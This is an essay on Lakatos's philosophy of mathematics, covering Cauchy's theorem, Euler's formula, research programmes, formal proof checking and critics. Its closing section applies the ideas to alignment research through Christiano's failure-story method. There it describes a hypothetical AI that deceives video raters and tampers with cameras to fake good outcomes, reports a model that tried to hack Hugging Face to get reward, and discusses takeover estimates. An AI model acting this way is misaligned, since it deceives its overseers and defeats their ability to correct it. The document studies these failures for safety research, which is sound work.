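In 1821 Cauchy published a proof about infinite sums of functions. A function is *continuous* if small enough changes in x make only small changes in its value, so that its graph has no jumps. A series of functions *converges* at x if the totals of its first 10, 100, 1,000 terms and so on settle down to a fixed number there. Cauchy's theorem was that if every term is continuous and the series converges at every x, then the sum is continuous too. (Historians dispute what Cauchy meant by convergence. The steps below follow the usual modern reading.)

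Abel noted this counterexample:

sin x − (1/2) sin 2x + (1/3) sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps at π. Between −π and π the sum equals x/2, so it approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as x approaches π. At π itself every term is 0, so the sum is 0. The table shows what happens just below π.

| Distance below π | Whole series | First 10 terms | First 100 terms | First 1,000 terms |
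|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.521 | 0.938 | 1.606 | 1.512 |
| 0.01 | 1.566 | 0.100 | 0.945 | 1.653 |
| 0.001 | 1.570 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.946 |

The series converges at each of these points, but whenever we move ten times closer to π, we need about ten times as many terms to get equally near the sum.

To see why this matters for the proof, write s(x) for the sum of the whole series, sₙ(x) for the total of its first n terms and rₙ(x) for the remainder. Cauchy had to show that s(x + h) is close to s(x) when h is small. The difference between them is no larger than three amounts added together:

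|s(x + h) − s(x)| ≤ |sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x + h)|

The first amount is small when h is small, because sₙ is a sum of finitely many continuous functions. The other two are small when n is large, because the series converges at x and at x + h. It seems to follow that we can make all three small together.

That step fails. At x = π with n = 10, the remainder is 0, and moving 0.01 below π changes the ten-term total by only 0.1. But the remainder at the new point is about 1.47. With 1,000 terms, that remainder falls below 0.1, but the total now differs by 1.65 between the two points. To make this difference small, we have to move closer to π, where 1,000 terms are again too few.

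Convergence guarantees a large enough n for each point separately, but the proof needs one n that works for all points. Seidel found this hidden lemma, now called *uniform convergence*. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for every margin of error ε > 0, there is a number N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for every n ≥ N and every x in the interval. The proof then works because we can first choose an n that makes both remainders smaller than ε/3, wherever x + h lies, and then choose h small enough to make the first amount smaller than ε/3.

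### Abel's response and Seidel's

Abel responded by retreating to power series, which are sums of the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … In a letter of 1826 that Lakatos quotes, he explains that careless reasoning had rarely led to paradoxes because analysts had mostly worked with power series. This is some reason to expect power series to be safe, but it comes from past experience, not from the proof, and Abel didn't identify any step that had failed.

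Currie objects that Abel's restriction to power series leaves out many functions for which the theorem holds. One example is sin x + (1/4) sin 2x + (1/9) sin 3x + …, which is continuous everywhere, but no power series around 0 can equal it, because its graph is vertical there. Abel's version also has no new consequences, since everything it says about power series already followed from Cauchy's version.

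Seidel's response does better on all four tests. A careful reader of the proof could have found his condition, uniform convergence, without knowing Abel's series, and the condition shows which step was faulty. It also covers the example that Abel's restriction excludes, because the remainder after n terms is less than 1/n at every x. It explains why Abel's restriction to power series was safe, since power series converge uniformly on any closed interval strictly inside their interval of convergence.

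Seidel's theorem implies that if a convergent series of continuous functions has a jump in its sum, the number of terms needed to approximate the sum closely must grow without limit near the jump. Abel's series behaves this way, but it prompted the theorem, so it is a weak test. Another test is a series whose successive totals are x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1. The totals shrink to 0 for every x below 1 but stay at 1 when x = 1, so the sum jumps there. The total falls below 0.1 after 22 terms at x = 0.9, 230 terms at 0.99 and 2,302 terms at 0.999.

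Uniform convergence is useful for other theorems as well. Suppose the first n terms of a series add up to zero everywhere except for a triangular spike of height n between x = 0 and x = 2/n. The spike always has area 1. As n grows, it gets narrower and eventually lies to the left of any given positive x, so the whole series adds up to zero everywhere, and the area under the sum is 0. But the areas of the individual terms add up to 1. This mismatch cannot happen if a series converges uniformly on an interval of finite length.

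The spikes also show a weakness in Seidel's theorem. Their sum is zero everywhere, so it is continuous, as Cauchy said it should be. But the series does not converge uniformly, because the total of the first n terms always reaches n somewhere. Seidel's condition guarantees a continuous sum, but it also excludes some series, like this one, whose sums are continuous.

### The drilled cube

Lemma-incorporation can also exclude polyhedra that satisfy Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. The class's theorem was that the formula holds for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, so that two opposite faces become square rings. This drilled cube has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but the theorem excludes it for two reasons. It is not simple, because it would inflate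 into a ring instead of a ball. Its ring-shaped faces are also not simply connected, because a single cut from the outer edge to the inner edge does not divide them.

The drilled cube has the same shape as the picture frame, whose count is 0, except that the frame has mitred corners. If we draw those eight mitre lines on the drilled cube's two ring-shaped faces, we add 8 edges and replace 2 faces with 8. This lowers the count by 2 and gives us the frame. So the drilled cube satisfies the formula because two departures from the theorem's conditions cancel out. The tunnel lowers the count by 2, and each ring-shaped face raises it by 1.

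Nobody could discover this from the class's theorem, because it doesn't cover solids that violate either of its conditions. Both conditions are sensible, and each came from a step that had failed, but Currie asks whether anyone should be satisfied with such a theorem. If the aim is to find out where V − E + F = 2 holds, excluding solids with tunnels may be enough. But if the aim is to understand how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, the excluded solids are the most informative ones.

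### A formula for the excluded solids

The two failed lemmas already provide most of what we need for a more general formula. Let c be the number of separate surfaces, g the number of tunnels and r the number of extra face boundaries. An ordinary face has one boundary and adds nothing to r, while a ring has two and adds 1. Then:

V − E + F = 2(c − g) + r

Each separate surface contributes 2. Each tunnel subtracts 2, as Zeta's gluing argument shows, and each extra boundary adds 1, because drawing a diagonal across a ring adds an edge but no face.

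| Solid | V − E + F | c | g | r | 2(c − g) + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crested cube | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Drilled cube | 16 − 24 + 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For an ordinary cube, c is 1 and both g and r are 0, so we get Euler's formula back. Currie recommends generalising this way, by adding a quantity that is zero in all the original cases. The general formula covers everything that the class's theorem covered, as well as solids that the theorem excluded.

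It also has consequences that are easy to check. Consider a cube with a hollow inside shaped like a picture frame. It has two surfaces and one tunnel, so its count should be 2(2 − 1) = 2. The cube and the frame together have 24 vertices, 44 edges and 22 faces, which gives 24 − 44 + 22 = 2.

Solids can satisfy Euler's formula for different reasons. In a passage that Corfield quotes, Omega wants to find the secret of "Eulerianness", the property of satisfying the formula. Zeta replies that it may be a mere accident of some polyhedra, and would drop the question and look for a better one. Corfield answers that the property did turn out to be worth having, because it picks out the polyhedra that can be inflated into a ball. That is true of polyhedra with a single surface and no ring-shaped faces. But a cube with a hole drilled through it and a cube with a frame-shaped hollow inside also satisfy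 the formula, and neither can be inflated into a ball, which supports Zeta.

### How far should a concept stretch?

Gamma's cylinder still doesn't fit the general formula. It has one surface, no tunnels and one extra boundary, because its curved jacket is bounded by two circles. The formula gives 3, but Gamma counted 1. The formula relies on edges that run between vertices, and the cylinder has no vertices. If we mark one vertex on each circle, the count becomes 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, which matches the formula. This repair is better than calling the cylinder a joke because it identifies the step that failed.

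The cylinder is an example of *concept-stretching*, in which a counterexample leads people to apply a term more widely than before. Few people who guessed Euler's formula were thinking of solids with curved faces. The urchin stretches the concept differently because its faces pass through one another. Its count is −6, so the general formula would require g to be 4, although the urchin has no visible tunnels. It would be ad hoc to say it has four merely because the formula requires them. But gluing twelve flexible pentagons together in the urchin's pattern, without letting them cross, produces a surface that does have four tunnels.

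The formula fails in some of these cases. One example is made from an octahedron by keeping every other triangle and adding the three squares that cut through its middle. It has 6 vertices, 12 edges and 7 faces, with exactly two faces meeting at each edge, and 6 − 12 + 7 = 1. But the formula can only give an even number here, because none of the faces has an extra boundary. It fails because this surface has only one side, like a strip of paper whose ends have been joined after a half twist. Mathematicians later found a similar rule for such surfaces, in which the count can be odd.

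Currie asks how to distinguish interesting concept-stretching from the merely vexatious kind. Someone determined enough could classify continuous functions as polyhedra, invent "edges" and "faces" for them, and demand to know how many of each they have. Currie doubts that any general rule could settle all cases. The best he can suggest is that interesting stretching leads to significant growth, such as new conjectures worth investigating. He admits that this is hardly satisfactory. One problem is that people often can't tell whether stretching meets this criterion until afterwards.

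A counterexample is more worrying when it comes from applying the existing rules than when someone has to invent new ones for it, and people can see at least this difference beforehand. The seven-faced surface already has vertices, edges and faces, and we count them as we would on a cube. A continuous function has none until somebody defines them, and that person could choose definitions that produce almost any number.

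### Research programmes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos turned to the natural sciences in 1964. He was then working in the department of Karl Popper, who held that scientists should propose theories that observations could refute, and abandon those that observations do refute. Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep refuted theories and are right to do so. For example, if the earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year. Astronomers kept his theory even though they could not detect this shift until 1838, when they had better instruments.

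Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gave an early account of his alternative, which was to judge a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number and positions of the planets, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the belt. If a planet leaves its expected orbit, for example, they keep Newton's law of gravitation and look for an unknown body that might be pulling on the planet.

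This could turn into an excuse for never admitting a mistake, so Lakatos added a condition. A programme is *progressive* if its successive theories make new predictions and some of these succeed. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet last seen in 1682, and astronomers sighted it again in December 1758. A programme is *degenerating* if its new theories predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's main example was Marxism, whose defenders, he said, explained its failed predictions only after the fact. He later accepted an amendment from Elie Zahar, who argued that a known fact can count as a new prediction if the programme was not designed to explain it. An oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades thus counts as a new prediction of Einstein's theory of gravitation.

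Lakatos judged progress in fields without experiments by looking at the problems people were solving. He complained that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought it was fine to replace the original problem if the new one was more interesting. He considered a programme to be degenerating if people spent their time on problems they had created themselves while failing to solve the original one.

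In *Professor Lakatos Between the Hegelian Devil and the Popperian Deep Blue Sea*, Motterlini compares blaming a lemma in mathematics with changing the protective belt in science, because both direct the refutation away from the core. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. The central claims of a research programme can survive unchanged, whereas a global counterexample in the dialogue forces the class to discard the conjecture as it stood and keep only the idea of the proof.

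The later account is more lenient than the dialogue in another way. Lambda's rules require the class to find the faulty lemma, whereas scientists in a research programme may put an unexplained failure into what Lakatos calls "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on. Lakatos even defended Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, although its basic assumptions contradicted one another. But the later account is also stricter, because a research programme has to predict more over time and some of its new predictions have to prove correct. A repaired theorem doesn't need new predictions, and adding a condition usually makes it apply to fewer cases.

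Judgements about programmes can also be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, argued that explaining IQ differences between groups by their environments was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn reported rises in IQ scores between generations that were far too large for heredity to explain, and the programme Urbach had criticised became the leading one.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that such reversals leave Lakatos with a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered. If they may continue for as long as they like, the standard forbids nothing. Lakatos replied that his standard was for appraising programmes, not for telling scientists what to do, though he insisted that people who stay with a degenerating programme should admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the dilemma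 unsolved. Lakatos's demand for honesty does still rule out presenting a programme as successful when its predictions have failed.

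## Does real mathematics work this way?

Lakatos worked out only two cases in detail, Euler's formula and Cauchy's theorem about continuous functions. From them he drew a list of responses to counterexamples, a history of how mathematicians moved from the worse responses to the better ones, and a general method of discovery. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, monster-barring might be a common mistake even if Cauchy never made the error Lakatos attributes to him and most theorems develop in some other way.

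### Mathematics that grows without counterexamples

In *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, Feferman (1981) raises ten objections, most of them to Lakatos's general method. Although Feferman was a logician, he agreed with Lakatos that logic gives no direct account of how mathematics grows. He complained that Lakatos "plays only one tune on a single instrument".

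No counterexample forced mathematicians to justify imaginary numbers, or to add points at infinity to geometry. Group theory and linear algebra came from a search for abstract concepts that would organise many known results. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) quotes Michael Atiyah on a similar case. He published a theorem in topology without understanding why it was true. Nothing refuted the theorem, but years later he and others generalised it, and in the new framework it was obvious.

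Feferman also points out that every conjecture Lakatos discusses has the form "everything of kind A has property B". Most of Lakatos's responses depend on this form, because they change what counts as an A or add conditions to it. Many mathematical statements have no such A to narrow. One of Feferman's examples is that 641 divides 2³² + 1. This is true, since 2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417, but if it were false, nobody could rescue it by restricting it to well-behaved cases.

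Euler refuted Pierre de Fermat's conjecture that 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime for every n by finding a factor of 4,294,967,297, the value for n = 5. Nobody replied that 4,294,967,297 was a "monster" that shouldn't count as a number. Fermat had left no proof to search for a faulty lemma, so mathematicians gave up the conjecture. This is a historical case of surrender, the one response for which Lakatos cites no mathematician, and it was reasonable here. It also fits Feferman's claim that the positive integers are a "crystal-clear" concept. He says that in the history of number theory, criticism of a proof has never turned into criticism of the basic concepts of number.

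Lakatos dates his method to the 1840s, and Currie asks how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it. Lakatos's partial answer is an older procedure called analysis-synthesis, in which one assumes the conjecture, derives consequences until they reach a known truth, and then tries to reverse the argument. This can produce a first proof of a true conjecture, but it does not help to improve a false one, because a false consequence shows that something is wrong without showing what to change. Feferman adds that Lakatos says too little about where first proofs come from. Cauchy's argument is already well developed when the Teacher presents it.

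Feferman also objects that ordinary logic can describe the same repairs. A proof rests on two claims, that every A has certain properties and that anything with all those properties has B. If the second claim fails, one adds properties to the list until B follows. This is accurate, but it omits what Lakatos cared about most, which is that the new condition must come from a step of the proof. Without that requirement, the quickest way to make the list imply B is to add B itself, as Alpha does in his joke definition of a polyhedron.

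Feferman's last complaint is that nothing in Lakatos's account is specific to mathematics. What Lakatos says about proofs would apply as well to any "more or less convincing argument". This is a serious fault in a philosophy of mathematics, but it makes the account easier to apply to arguments outside mathematics.

### Definitions that no proof produced

Lakatos thought that good definitions tend to come from proofs, as uniform convergence did. Werndl tested this on ergodic theory, which studies how systems such as gases and stirred fluids behave in the long run. She examined ten definitions of randomness, counting variants, and found that only one of them was proof-generated. Mathematicians justified the others in three ways that Lakatos does not discuss:

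- The definition captures an idea that helps to describe the natural world.
- It is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already consider valuable.
- It removes a redundant condition from an older definition.

Her example of the second kind is *weak mixing*. A system is *ergodic* if nobody can divide its possible states into two parts, each of non-zero size, so that the system never passes from one to the other. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked what a system must be like for two copies of it, running side by side, to be ergodic as a pair. The answer is that, for any two regions A and B of possible states,

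μ(Tⁿ(A) ∩ B) → μ(A)μ(B)

as n grows, if we ignore a set of times that makes up a vanishing share of the total. Here μ is the size of a region as a fraction of the whole, and Tⁿ(A) is where the states in A have moved after n steps. Suppose that A is a dyed fifth of a glass of water. At almost all late times, about a fifth of any other region will be dyed.

Rotating a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step is ergodic but not weakly mixing. A point moved this way eventually comes close to every position on the circle. But two points moved together always stay the same distance apart, so a pair that starts close together never becomes a pair that is far apart. The rotation is therefore not ergodic on pairs of points, as weak mixing requires.

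Hopf reached the definition by asking what was equivalent to a property that already interested him, and no counterexample prompted the question. (In another paper from the same year he arrived at weak mixing after failing to prove a conjecture about a stronger property, which is a little closer to Lakatos's pattern.)

Werndl's study agrees with Lakatos that a definition drawn from the proof deals with counterexamples better than monster-barring, exception-barring or monster-adjustment. But she objects that his account is incomplete, because mathematicians also have good reasons for definitions when they have no counterexample to deal with.

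### Did Cauchy make a mistake?

Lakatos gave two incompatible accounts of Cauchy's theorem. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the theorem is false, and Seidel later finds the hidden lemma in Cauchy's proof. In a later essay, "Cauchy and the Continuum", Lakatos argued that the theorem was true as Cauchy had understood it. Currie explains that, on this reading, Seidel reinterpreted Cauchy's proof within a different theory of the number line rather than correcting it.

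The later reading relies on *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If Cauchy's number line contained them, his theorem required a series to converge at points infinitely close to π as well as at ordinary points. If we repeatedly move ten times closer to π and add up ten times as many terms of Abel's series, the amount by which the total falls short of the full sum approaches about 0.62. At an infinitesimal distance below π, a correspondingly infinite number of terms would still fall short by about 0.62. Abel's series therefore does not converge there, so it is not a counterexample.

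Feferman finds this ingenious but unhistorical. Abraham Robinson, who built the first coherent theory of actual infinitesimals in the twentieth century, had considered the same theorem and concluded that it still needed an extra assumption. Robinson allowed infinitely many terms but kept x an ordinary number, whereas Lakatos got a true theorem by also letting x take infinitesimally shifted values. Cauchy defined an infinitesimal as a variable whose values shrink towards 0, not as a fixed, infinitely small number. Feferman concedes that Cauchy was equivocal and often reasoned with infinitesimals in practice, but he doubts that Cauchy had a coherent theory for Robinson to justify.

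Other details also conflict with the tidy story. According to Feferman, Cauchy already knew the troublesome series, because Joseph Fourier had used it in a memoir on heat in 1807. Feferman reports the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness's view that Cauchy designed the theorem to cast doubt on Fourier's work. If that is right, the counterexample came before the conjecture, which was an attack on it. The physicist George Stokes also discovered uniform convergence, independently of Seidel.

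This makes Cauchy's theorem poor evidence about how mathematicians came to make such repairs, but it doesn't affect the repair itself. For ordinary numbers, the theorem is false without an extra condition, and the proof shows where the condition is needed.

### Monsters outside Lakatos's classroom

*Mathematical Monsters* describes another episode that resembles Lakatos's pattern. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère published what he took to be a proof that a continuous function has a definite rate of change everywhere except at isolated points. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a function that is continuous everywhere but has no rate of change anywhere, because its graph is jagged at every scale. Charles Hermite wrote privately that he turned away from such functions in horror, and Henri Poincaré compared them to a museum of malformed foetuses. The philosopher Hans Hahn went to the other extreme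 and wanted to expel intuition from mathematical reasoning. Similar curves, called fractals, are now an established part of mathematics.

The essay ranks the responses much as Lakatos does. It describes monster-barring as crude, exception-barring as a significant improvement, and using monsters to deepen proofs as the most successful response. It rates monster-adjustment more highly than Lakatos does, and says this may be the best remedy when the supposed counterexample comes from a misreading.

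Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, report Ian Dove's more favourable view of monster-barring. Dove argues that a proof must include answers to objections as well as support for its conclusion, and that monster-barring is one way of answering them. But even a bad answer could meet this requirement. Dove's example is also a weak defence of monster-barring, because it openly restricts Euler's formula to convex, simply connected polyhedra, which is closer to what Lakatos calls exception-barring.

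People also disagree about why mathematicians changed their habits. The sociologist David Bloor linked monster-barring to closed communities that fear outsiders, and the better methods to competitive institutions such as the Prussian universities of the 1840s. He conceded that Seidel's paper appeared in Munich, outside Prussia. John Worrall, one of Lakatos's editors, replied with Poincaré's observation that Hermite and Joseph Bertrand had the same education and influences but were very different mathematicians. Both Bloor and Worrall used Lakatos's descriptions of the responses while arguing about their causes.

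### Watching mathematicians at work

Online collaborations let researchers study mathematical conversations without reconstructing them from published papers. Martin and Pease examined one in which 27 people solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 74 minutes. The problem concerns a finite set of points, no three in a straight line. A line through one point rotates clockwise until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Solvers had to prove that, for some starting point and line, every point becomes a pivot infinitely often.

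Martin and Pease sorted the 174 comments by their main activity:

| Main activity | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Giving examples or counterexamples | 33% |
| Making conjectures | 20% |
| Working on a proof | 14% |
| Forming concepts | 10% |
| Other, such as clarification and social remarks | 23% |

The large share of examples agrees with Lakatos's emphasis on them. But the categories are activities, not Lakatos's responses to counterexamples, so the figures do not measure how often anyone barred a monster or incorporated a lemma. Martin and Pease say that, with enough ingenuity, they could fit most of their examples into one or more of his categories, and that the choice of category depends on context. This is evidence that his list has good coverage, but it also means two people could classify the same remark differently.

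They describe one clear case of monster-adjustment. The problem calls the process a "windmill", and several participants pictured a sail extending from the pivot in only one direction. On that reading, an equilateral triangle with a point at its centre seemed to refute the claim. It stopped being a counterexample once the participants understood that the line extends in both directions. Rho's treatment of the urchin looked like an evasion, but this adjustment was correct because the problem did say "line". Unlike researchers working on an open conjecture, the participants also knew that the claim was true, because Olympiad problems ask for proofs of true statements. An apparent counterexample was therefore more likely to be a misreading than a refutation.

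Martin and Pease also sampled discussions from MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's research questions. Participants acknowledged and corrected errors in 37% of the sample, and 34% of the responses gave explicit examples as evidence for or against a conjecture. However, participants rarely disagreed seriously, and few proposed new concepts. Mathematicians evidently make and correct many mistakes without anything like the long quarrel over polyhedra.

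### What a computer can check

Lakatos's editors considered a fully rigorous derivation beyond serious doubt, once its axioms are granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that rigour also depends on a choice of logic, because some proofs valid in ordinary logic are invalid in the stricter *intuitionistic* logic. When Lakatos was writing, few important theorems had derivations that anyone could check mechanically, but many now do.

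The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it is to check a very long proof by hand. Groups describe symmetry, and simple groups are those that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called *sporadic* groups. Scientific American (2015) puts the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker's history of the classification, in *Big mathematics*, therefore includes trust and consensus.

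In 2012 Georges Gonthier's team finished a computer-checked version of a 255-page proof about groups, after six years' work. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for users of the proof-checking system Lean, one participant thought it hopeless to ask humans to do the same for the whole classification of finite simple groups and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

The history of the classification of finite simple groups partly supports both Lakatos and his editors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part about a class of groups called quasithin was unfinished until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in 2004. Mathematicians had relied on an incomplete proof for about twenty years, as Lakatos would have expected. But the theorem did not change, and his editors could reply that a proof with a missing part is not a fully rigorous derivation.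 A proof checker would have rejected it. Once a theorem has passed such a check, it would be odd to call it a guess, except in the sense that its axioms might be wrong.

A computer still checks only the statement someone has written down. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a Lean version of the statement of the classification without its proof. To state the theorem, van Doorn and his collaborators first had to define the sporadic groups, and the theorem's content depends heavily on such definitions. If "sporadic" meant "finite, simple and in none of the families", the classification would be true by definition, as in Alpha's joke, and a computer would accept a proof of a few lines.

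Euler's formula shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone enters V − E + F = 2 and declares V, E and F to be natural numbers. For a cube, Lean calculates 8 − 12 as 0 and then adds 6, which gives 6 instead of 2. Every ordinary polyhedron has more edges than vertices, so the formula now means that every polyhedron has exactly two faces. An AI system could refute it with a cube, and Lean would correctly accept the refutation, but this would reveal nothing about Euler's conjecture. Declaring the numbers as integers, which can be negative, fixes the problem, as does writing V + F = E + 2.

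Currie explains that Lakatos, in his later work, called an informal theorem that contradicts a formal one a *heuristic falsifier* of the formal theory. For example, we know that a cube has a count of 2, so a formal statement that gives 6 is a bad translation. Lakatos noted that the informal belief can also be wrong. Mathematicians' informal ideas about sets turned out to be contradictory, so a formal theory of sets could not simply agree with them. Someone therefore has to decide whether to change the formal statement or the informal belief. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct, but it cannot make this decision, and people can still disagree about whether the proof's definitions are right. The pupils raise the same worry at the end of the dialogue, when they translate Euler's formula into algebra and doubt whether it still means the same thing.

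The list of responses is the best supported of the three things Lakatos drew from his cases. Feferman and Werndl accept that mathematicians respond to counterexamples in these ways, and the same responses appear in calculus and in online conversations. The history is less well supported, since Lakatos changed his mind about one of his two main cases. The evidence is weakest for a general method of mathematical discovery, and Lakatos may never have meant to claim one. Werndl cites Brendan Larvor's observation that Lakatos explicitly says in his doctoral thesis that the account does not apply to all of mathematics.

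## What plays the part of conjecture, proof and counterexample in alignment research?

Feferman complained that what Lakatos says about proofs would apply to any "more or less convincing argument". An argument that an AI system will be safe fits that description. Its steps rest on assumptions, and critics can look for cases where an assumption or the conclusion is false.

Alignment researchers seldom compare their work to Lakatos's account of mathematics. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists Lakatos's 1970 essay on research programmes in its references, but not *Proofs and Refutations*. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) does list *Proofs and Refutations*, but its subject is how research ideas develop. Other philosophers have had more influence. Shimi (2022), in *Methodological Therapy*, drew on Gaston Bachelard after interviewing alignment researchers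 about how they work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns Nora Ammann's essays on the philosophy of alignment research into rules, and is partly concerned with avoiding claims that nothing could refute. No published work seems to sort alignment proposals by Lakatos's categories, so the matches below are this report's own.

### Matching the terms

The conjecture in an alignment proposal is that a training method avoids serious misalignment under certain assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, hold that every alignment technique has failure modes, meaning conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. If they are right, nobody can defend the claim that a method always works, so the conjecture needs assumptions that specify when it works.

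The counterpart of a proof is a *safety argument*, the reasoning from the proposer's assumptions to the conclusion that the method is safe. These assumptions correspond to lemmas. A counterexample may be a demonstrated failure, in which a real system goes wrong, or a *failure story*, a concrete, coherent account of how the method could lead to serious misalignment.

A failure story refutes less than a strange polyhedron does. Anyone can check by counting that the picture frame violates Euler's formula, but describing an AI system that deceives its developers doesn't show that their training method will produce one. The story refutes only the claim that the method would work in every plausible situation, so the method might still work in the situation that arises.

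### Christiano's method

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described how he works on preventing what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this may depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet. Christiano therefore deliberately aimed for the stronger claim, that a method would work however those facts turned out.

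He also required a method to be *competitive*, so that developers could use it without giving up much performance. An AI system that does nothing is safe, but it would not stop anyone from building a more useful and more dangerous one.

The method alternates between thinking of a training algorithm that might work and thinking of a plausible story in which it fails. What Christiano does next depends on where he is stuck:

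- If he has no failure story for a family of algorithms, he looks for one that would defeat the whole family.
- If he still can't find one, he adds detail to an algorithm, because a precise proposal is easier to attack than a vague one.
- If every known algorithm fails, he tries to design a new one that handles the existing stories.
- If he can't think of a new algorithm, he adds detail to the stories. Some may contradict themselves or known facts. He may then write down an explicit assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it.
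- If the stories hold up, he tries to combine them into a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible.

The best result would be a precise algorithm for which nobody can find a failure story. Researchers would then build and test it. Christiano also counts a general explanation of why the problem is impossible as a success, because it might reveal what further assumptions any working method would need. Gamma's surrender in Lakatos's classroom led to no such explanation.

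Much depends on which stories count as plausible, because one could say of any algorithm that it did not work and then something bad happened. Christiano starts from this trivial story and fills it in by asking what kind of system training produced, why it did well during training, and why it later did harm. Sometimes the details conflict and he has to back up, as happened with his first story about a proposal called imitative generalization. He stops when he is fairly convinced that someone could fill in the rest consistently. He admits that this takes judgement, because nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a mathematician can specify a graph.

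### Judging the future by video

Christiano's first example is an AI system that watches the world through cameras and controls motors. Its developers train one part to predict what the cameras will record if the system takes various actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the developers train another part to predict the ratings. The system then searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly.

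Christiano didn't write out a safety argument for this method, but a natural one has five lemmas. In his failure story, the AI understands the world much better than the people rating the videos. It finds a plan for gaining influence that they wouldn't recognise as one, and uses the influence to tamper with the cameras. The cameras then produce convincing fake footage that looks better than any future the AI could really bring about. The table shows which lemmas the story refutes.

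| Lemma | In the failure story |
|---|---|
| The AI correctly predicts what the cameras will record | True |
| The recordings show what is really happening | False, because the AI has tampered with the cameras |
| People watching the videos can tell good plans from bad ones | False, because they cannot recognise the bad plan |
| The AI correctly predicts how people will rate the videos | True |
| The search finds plans with high predicted ratings | True |

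The conjecture is that this method avoids egregious misalignment in every plausible situation. The story refutes both the conjecture and two of the lemmas, so it is what Lakatos calls a global and local counterexample, like the hollow cube. Making the other three lemmas more secure would not help, because better predictions and a more thorough search would make it easier for the AI to find the fiction.

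A proposer could easily forget to state the lemma that recordings show what is really happening, because they usually do, and it would then be a hidden lemma.

In 2021 Christiano thought this kind of reward hacking was likely eventually but far from certain. By the time he wrote *returning to arc* (2026), related failures had occurred in real systems. He writes that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to get reward. This was a less elaborate failure than the camera plot. He adds that if developers penalise such behaviour, models may keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

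One response to the camera story is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Several proposals do this, including iterated amplification and debate, and Christiano looked for one story in which they would all fail. Suppose the AI has learned from a huge number of videos to predict even events that no camera sees, such as what code is running on a computer. Its knowledge is too complex to divide into pieces that the assistants could work out. The developers' system is uncompetitive if they don't rely on that knowledge, but if they do, the AI may again choose a plan in which computers tamper with the cameras, and the assistants have no way to find out. This story is more useful than a separate objection to each proposal because it shows what a new proposal would have to do differently.

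### What happened to the search for a worst-case solution

In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible story of egregious misalignment. His later estimates concern different questions. In *returning to arc*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The 2021 estimate had no such deadline and did not concern a particular plan, so we can't conclude from the lower number alone that he became more pessimistic about finding such a strategy.

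He also gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He explained to a reader that by "break down" he means developers could no longer use the methods to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. The other 70–80% includes cases where developers apply workable methods badly, so it is not the chance that AI will be safe. The introduction to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports his view that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

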